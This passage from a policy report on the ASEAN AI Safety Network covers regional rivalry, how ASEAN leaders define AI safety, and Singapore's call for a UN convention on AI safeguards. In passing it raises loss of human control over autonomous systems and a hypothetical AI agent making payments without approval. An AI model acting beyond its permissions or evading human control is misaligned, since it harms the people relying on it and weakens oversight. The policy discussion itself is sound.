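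The partners also have other aims. Quijano describes Pax Silica, the American-led technology partnership that the Philippines has joined, as an attempt to steer countries away from China. On the weekend before the Manila meetings, Australia and Japan signed an American-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which China dominates. Japan's January statement with ASEAN provides for mapping the Japanese-led Hiroshima Process's international code of conduct for AI developers onto ASEAN's guide to generative AI. China has had its own Global AI Governance Initiative since 2023, and Kao has described its approach as focused on sovereignty.

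Even Japan's help is partly competitive. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan backs ASEAN’s needs-driven AI initiative* (2026) contrasts Japan's "made-to-order" approach, which respects each country's language and culture, with the pre-packaged AI systems that the United States and China are trying to spread. Quijano similarly attributes Japan's appeal to ASEAN's wish to hedge between the United States and China.

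So far, the rivalry is much clearer in chips and data centres than in safety testing. In November 2026, new American export controls tightened licensing requirements for companies operating in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia, and threatened the business of renting computing power to Chinese firms. A Malaysian data centre cannot both satisfy those rules and keep all its Chinese customers. No similar rule stops Malaysia from taking a Japanese course on model testing and discussing safeguards with China in the same month. None of the reports on the November offers suggests that a partner made safety assistance conditional on rejecting another's standards.

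If Laos learns about AI regulation from one partner and Cambodia from another, they may gradually end up with different definitions and reporting forms, even though neither government chose a side. A working ASEAN AI Safe could ask every partner to use common test methods and publish results in the same format. It could also work with China, which does not belong to the international network, and test open-weight Chinese models alongside American ones. Until ASEAN AI Safe has staff to do this, partners will deal with the working group or individual ministries, and their programmes will be harder to combine later.

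## What leaders and ministers mean by AI safety

ASEAN AI Safe has no agreed first task, so its work will depend partly on what governments want protection from. Their leaders and ministers seldom define AI safety, but between July 2025 and November 2026 they spoke about four kinds of danger: unethical or harmful use, fraud and misinformation, dependence on foreign companies, and loss of human control over advanced AI.

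Suppose a Malaysian ministry buys an American company's AI agent to process welfare claims. An official concerned about ethics would check whether it wrongly rejects applicants from some groups, while one concerned about fraud would check whether it accepts forged documents. An official worried about dependence would want a plan in case the company raises its price or withdraws the service. One worried about loss of control would test whether staff can stop the agent halfway through a task and undo what it has done. A government may want all of these precautions, but a small secretariat would have to choose where to start.

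| Speaker | Date and occasion | Audience | Dangers stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kao Kim Hourn, ASEAN Secretary-General | 26 July 2025, World AI Conference, Shanghai | Conference delegates | Misinformation, deepfakes, cybersecurity breaches, bias |
| Kao | 12 August 2025, ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit | Governments and businesses | AI agents without human oversight, bias, manipulation |
| Anwar Ibrahim, Malaysia's prime minister | 26 October 2025, ASEAN summit, Kuala Lumpur | ASEAN leaders and guests | Unethical or badly governed use |
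| Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister | 28 October 2025, written statement | The press and public | Growth without ethical and safety practices |
| Kao | 18 July 2026, governance meeting, Shanghai | Ministers and delegates | AI advancing faster than rules |
| Vivian Balakrishnan, Singapore's foreign minister | 26 September 2026, UN General Assembly | UN member states | Loss of control, weapons, social disruption |
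| Anwar | 15 November 2026, ASEAN summit, Manila | ASEAN leaders | Dependence on a few global companies |

### Malaysia on ethics and foreign companies

Anwar mentioned the network in one sentence of his opening speech in Kuala Lumpur, according to *ASEAN Must Forge New Ties, Deepen Existing Ones Amid Rising Protectionism* (Mohamed, 2025). The sentence came in a passage about the regional economy, after the power grid, electric vehicles and the digital trade agreement. He said the network's purpose was to keep technology "our servant, not our master", and that it would embed ethics, safety and sound governance "in the use of artificial intelligence". The first phrase sounds like a worry about control, but the second points more towards how companies and ministries use AI than towards systems that people cannot stop.

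In the public part of the plenary session that day, Anwar spoke mainly about trade and did not mention AI (Bernama, *47TH ASEAN SUMMIT (PLENARY) OPENING REMARKS*, 2025). The leaders may have discussed it after reporters left the room.

Gobind was a little more specific. In a statement MyDIGITAL published two days later, he called the network a platform to "translate our shared principles into concrete action" and spoke of building a culture of transparency and accountability, but he did not say which action should come first. VietnamPlus' *ASEAN AI Safety Network to be based in Malaysia* reports that in January 2026 he listed capacity building, regulatory preparedness and safeguards, and said the network should deal with AI's risks and misuse while innovation continued. Regulatory preparedness is the most useful item on this list, because a ministry needs people who understand AI before it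 can write or enforce rules. Gobind seems to see safety largely as preparing institutions.

Gobind also had industrial ambitions. Malaysia wants to become an "AI nation" by 2030, and he told The Sun Malaysia that this required a structure enabling the country to "possess and lead in AI technology". Anwar made a similar case for the whole region at the Manila summit. Awani's *ASEAN perlu perkukuh keupayaan teknologi sendiri, lindungi kedaulatan data* (2026) reports that he argued the commercial interests of a few global technology companies should not determine how AI develops or how governments regulate it. He wanted ASEAN members to build technological capability together, protect data sovereignty (a country's control over data about its people and institutions) and create a governance framework to ensure transparency and accountability. The Star's *Anwar warns against tech giants dominating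 AI development, governance* (2026) adds that he connected the issue to AI's growing influence on national security.

Depending on foreign AI models can be a safety problem. The developer decides how thoroughly to test its model in Malay or Khmer, which safeguards to include and whether a government may examine them. It can also change the model after a hospital or tax office has started relying on it. But local ownership would not make a model safe. A Malaysian model could be just as biased or easy to misuse, and a developer with less money might test it less thoroughly. Keeping data in the country also does little to stop a local company from abusing it.

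Anwar's demand for transparency and accountability addresses this better, because governments could apply it to both local and foreign developers. A regional body that examined foreign models independently would be a natural response to his complaint about the technology companies. Awani's report of the speech does not mention ASEAN AI Safe.

### Kao's claim that AI "must not surpass or replace humans"

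Kao has described a wider range of dangers than the Malaysian leaders. *ASEAN To Establish AI Safety Initiative* (Anuar, 2025) reports that he spoke in Shanghai in July 2025 about misinformation, deepfakes and cybersecurity breaches, and warned that poorly governed AI could deepen inequality and erode privacy. In his August *Special Address, ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025* (Kao, 2025), he told governments and businesses that AI agents operating without human oversight raise serious ethical and safety concerns.

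He then went much further, claiming that despite differing national interests there was a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". Kao repeated this almost word for word in Shanghai in July 2026. The phrase could mean that developers should stop short of building AI more capable than people, that AI should not take people's jobs, or that people should keep the final say over what AI does.

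The first reading would be hard to call a consensus, because AI already outperformed people at many tasks when Kao spoke, and leading developers are openly trying to extend that lead. The second fits poorly with the rest of his August address, which cited a forecast that AI would raise the region's GDP by 10 to 18 per cent by 2030. Part of any such gain would probably come from AI doing work that people do now. Kao most likely meant that people should remain in charge. Few governments would dispute that, and it is consistent with his warning about unsupervised agents.

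The declaration and the guides are all voluntary, so they cannot commit ASEAN's members to a limit on AI's abilities. CADE's summary of the declaration does not mention such a limit. In an article on AI and the regional economy, ASEAN (2026) describes the guides as practical guidance for organisations that design, develop and deploy AI.

The 2024 guide includes human-centricity among its principles. It recommends that organisations decide how closely people should supervise a system based on how likely and how severe any harm would be. A shop might let software recommend products without anyone checking each one, whereas a doctor should review a diagnosis made by AI. The guide therefore supports human oversight where mistakes matter, but it also allows AI to make some decisions alone. The foreign ministers' call for talks on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons comes closer to a firm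 limit, though only for military use.

Kao's phrase is therefore better evidence of his own concern, and perhaps of a mood among governments, than of ASEAN policy. If members wanted to act on that concern, they could start by agreeing on which decisions an AI agent must never make without a person's approval.

### AI for small firms and data flows

The Philippines and Singapore, ASEAN's chairs for 2026 and 2027, have given more attention to spreading AI use. Kao said in July 2026 that the Philippines' planned declaration on AI for small businesses would build talent and readiness in these firms, with support from public-private partnerships.

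Small firms that use AI have their own safety problems. A shop owner in Cebu who installs a chatbot may not know where it sends customers' details, or who is responsible if it wrongly tells a customer that a refund is available. The network could write a short checklist for such buyers or a standard set of questions to ask suppliers. This would be modest work, but it would give the network a role in the Philippine agenda.

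Philippine officials have also spoken about misuse. At a United Nations debate, apparently in September 2025, the Philippines called for safeguards so that digital societies narrow development divides, according to a Digital Watch summary. In Manila, ASEAN leaders adopted a Philippine-led declaration against fraudulent recruitment, including online job offers that lure people into trafficking and cyber-scam operations (Silvestre, 2026, *UN chief urges Asean to widen access to AI benefits*). The declaration addresses some of the same harm that Yeoh and Tan cited to argue for a safety network, but it does so by protecting migrant workers.

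Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, set out her country's plans for 2027 at a business conference in Jakarta on 17 June 2026. Baharudin (2026), in *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, reports that Singapore will build on the Philippines' work with small firms. It also intends to invest in shared language models, governance toolkits and training, strengthen arrangements for moving data across borders, and align ASEAN members' approaches to AI governance. Teo gave the example of SEA-LION, a shared open-source model trained on Southeast Asian languages and downloaded more than 200,000 times.

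Teo warned against a narrow idea of "AI sovereignty", saying that most countries cannot realistically own every layer of the technology, from chips to applications, and should aim to govern AI effectively and choose their own partners. Anwar's emphasis in Manila five months later was different, and Malaysia and Singapore could pull the network in different directions. A Malaysian project might help governments reduce their reliance on American models, while Singapore might prefer common rules that make it easier for companies to use any model across the region.

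But the disagreement is smaller than the slogans suggest. Teo accepted restrictions on data to protect personal information and national security, and Anwar welcomed the digital trade agreement, which is meant to support data flows. ASEAN's digital ministers had already agreed in the Bangkok Digital Declaration to promote the free flow of data, partly through model contract clauses (ASEAN, 2025). These clauses are standard terms that require a company to protect personal data it receives from another country. A Malaysian hospital could use them to share scans with researchers in Singapore and still decide what the researchers may do with the scans.

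The digital trade agreement gives Singapore a practical reason to concentrate on data. Ministers signed it on 14 November 2026, and it is due to enter into force 180 days later, according to Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*. That would be in mid-May 2027, while Singapore chairs ASEAN. Yeo (2026) reports, in *Implementation is the next test for Asean's digital economy pact, power grid*, that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong was already calling in Manila for practical digital and energy projects.

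### Singapore's call for a UN convention

Singapore has also given the clearest warning about losing control of AI. Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly that countries should explore all options, including "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". Garekar (2026) reports in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* that he gave three reasons: people could lose control of autonomous systems, rogue actors could use AI to create weapons of mass destruction, and AI could cause pervasive political, social and economic disruption. In his UN statement a year earlier, he welcomed AI's uses in peacekeeping and humanitarian work and said more briefly that it "requires guardrails", according to the United Nations (2025).

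At an Asia Society discussion covered in IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026), Balakrishnan called loss of control "a very real risk" and said that anyone who claimed absolute control of the kill switch, even an AI system's creator, was "fooling you". But he opposed halting AI development, which he compared to driving a fast car that needs brakes, seat belts and rules of the road.

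A framework convention is a treaty that sets out broad principles, creates institutions, and leaves many detailed obligations to later agreements. For example, governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and then negotiated the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement under it. For AI, a first treaty might commit countries to share information about serious incidents and set up a body to develop common tests. Later agreements could specify what a developer must do when a model fails a test.

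Balakrishnan suggested that a new institution might set technical standards for AI, and gave the International Telecommunication Union and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as examples. Both set standards, but the IAEA also sends inspectors to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Garekar's account mentions Balakrishnan's call for common standards but not inspections. Inspecting AI would be harder, because anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them, whereas inspectors can physically measure uranium. Inspectors might do better to monitor large data centres.

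The case for going to the UN is strong if loss of control is the main fear. Few of the most advanced developers are in Southeast Asia, so ASEAN could regulate every company based there and still face the consequences of an accident in California or Beijing. A UN treaty could also give Laos or Timor-Leste a formal say. But negotiations could take years while AI improves quickly, and a treaty without the United States and China would not cover most of the leading developers. If both joined, they might agree only to very general principles, much as ASEAN has.

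Some cooperation could start without a treaty. On 24 September, two days before the UN speech, Singapore's senior minister of state Tan Kiat How said at the FutureChina Global Forum that countries with different regulations could still find common ground on evaluation, incident reporting and communication, which would help prevent reckless competition (Lee 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). ASEAN AI Safe could try this regionally. If a bank in Thailand found that an AI agent had made payments without approval, it could report the model, its permissions and the sequence of events on a common form. Banks in other member states could then check their own agents for the same fault.

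Balakrishnan made the call for a convention in Singapore's national statement, so it is not an ASEAN position. But it shows that at least one member considers the most advanced AI dangerous in itself, beyond the misuse and poor governance that Malaysia emphasised when it presented the network.

### Whether the network will keep a sponsor

Malaysia still has responsibilities to the network after its chairmanship, as lead proponent and future host. The Star presented the choice of Kuala Lumpur in January 2026 as a sign of Malaysia's continuing commitment. Kao was still promoting the network in Shanghai six months later. Japan has also named the network as a channel for cooperation in a joint statement with ASEAN, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

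Singapore has good reasons to help the network. Its plans for governance toolkits and aligned rules overlap with the network's functions, and its AI safety institute has the testing experience that most other members lack. Tan's proposals on evaluation and incident reporting would also be easier to try among ASEAN's eleven governments than at the UN.

But support from other heads of government is hard to find. Baharudin's account of Singapore's priorities does not mention the network, and neither does Awani's report of Anwar's own speech in Manila. News reports leave things out, so this is weak evidence that either government has lost interest. A greater worry is that each new chair has its own projects to complete within a year. Singapore may also prefer to focus its diplomatic effort on a global institution, and a future Malaysian digital minister could have less reason than Gobind to finish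 a project from 2025.

The chair's attention may matter less than it did in 2025, when Malaysia needed the leaders to adopt a declaration, because the digital ministers will make the next decisions. Malaysia will probably remain the network's sponsor, but it needs at least one other government to contribute something tangible. Singapore could do so cheaply by lending the secretariat an evaluator for a year.
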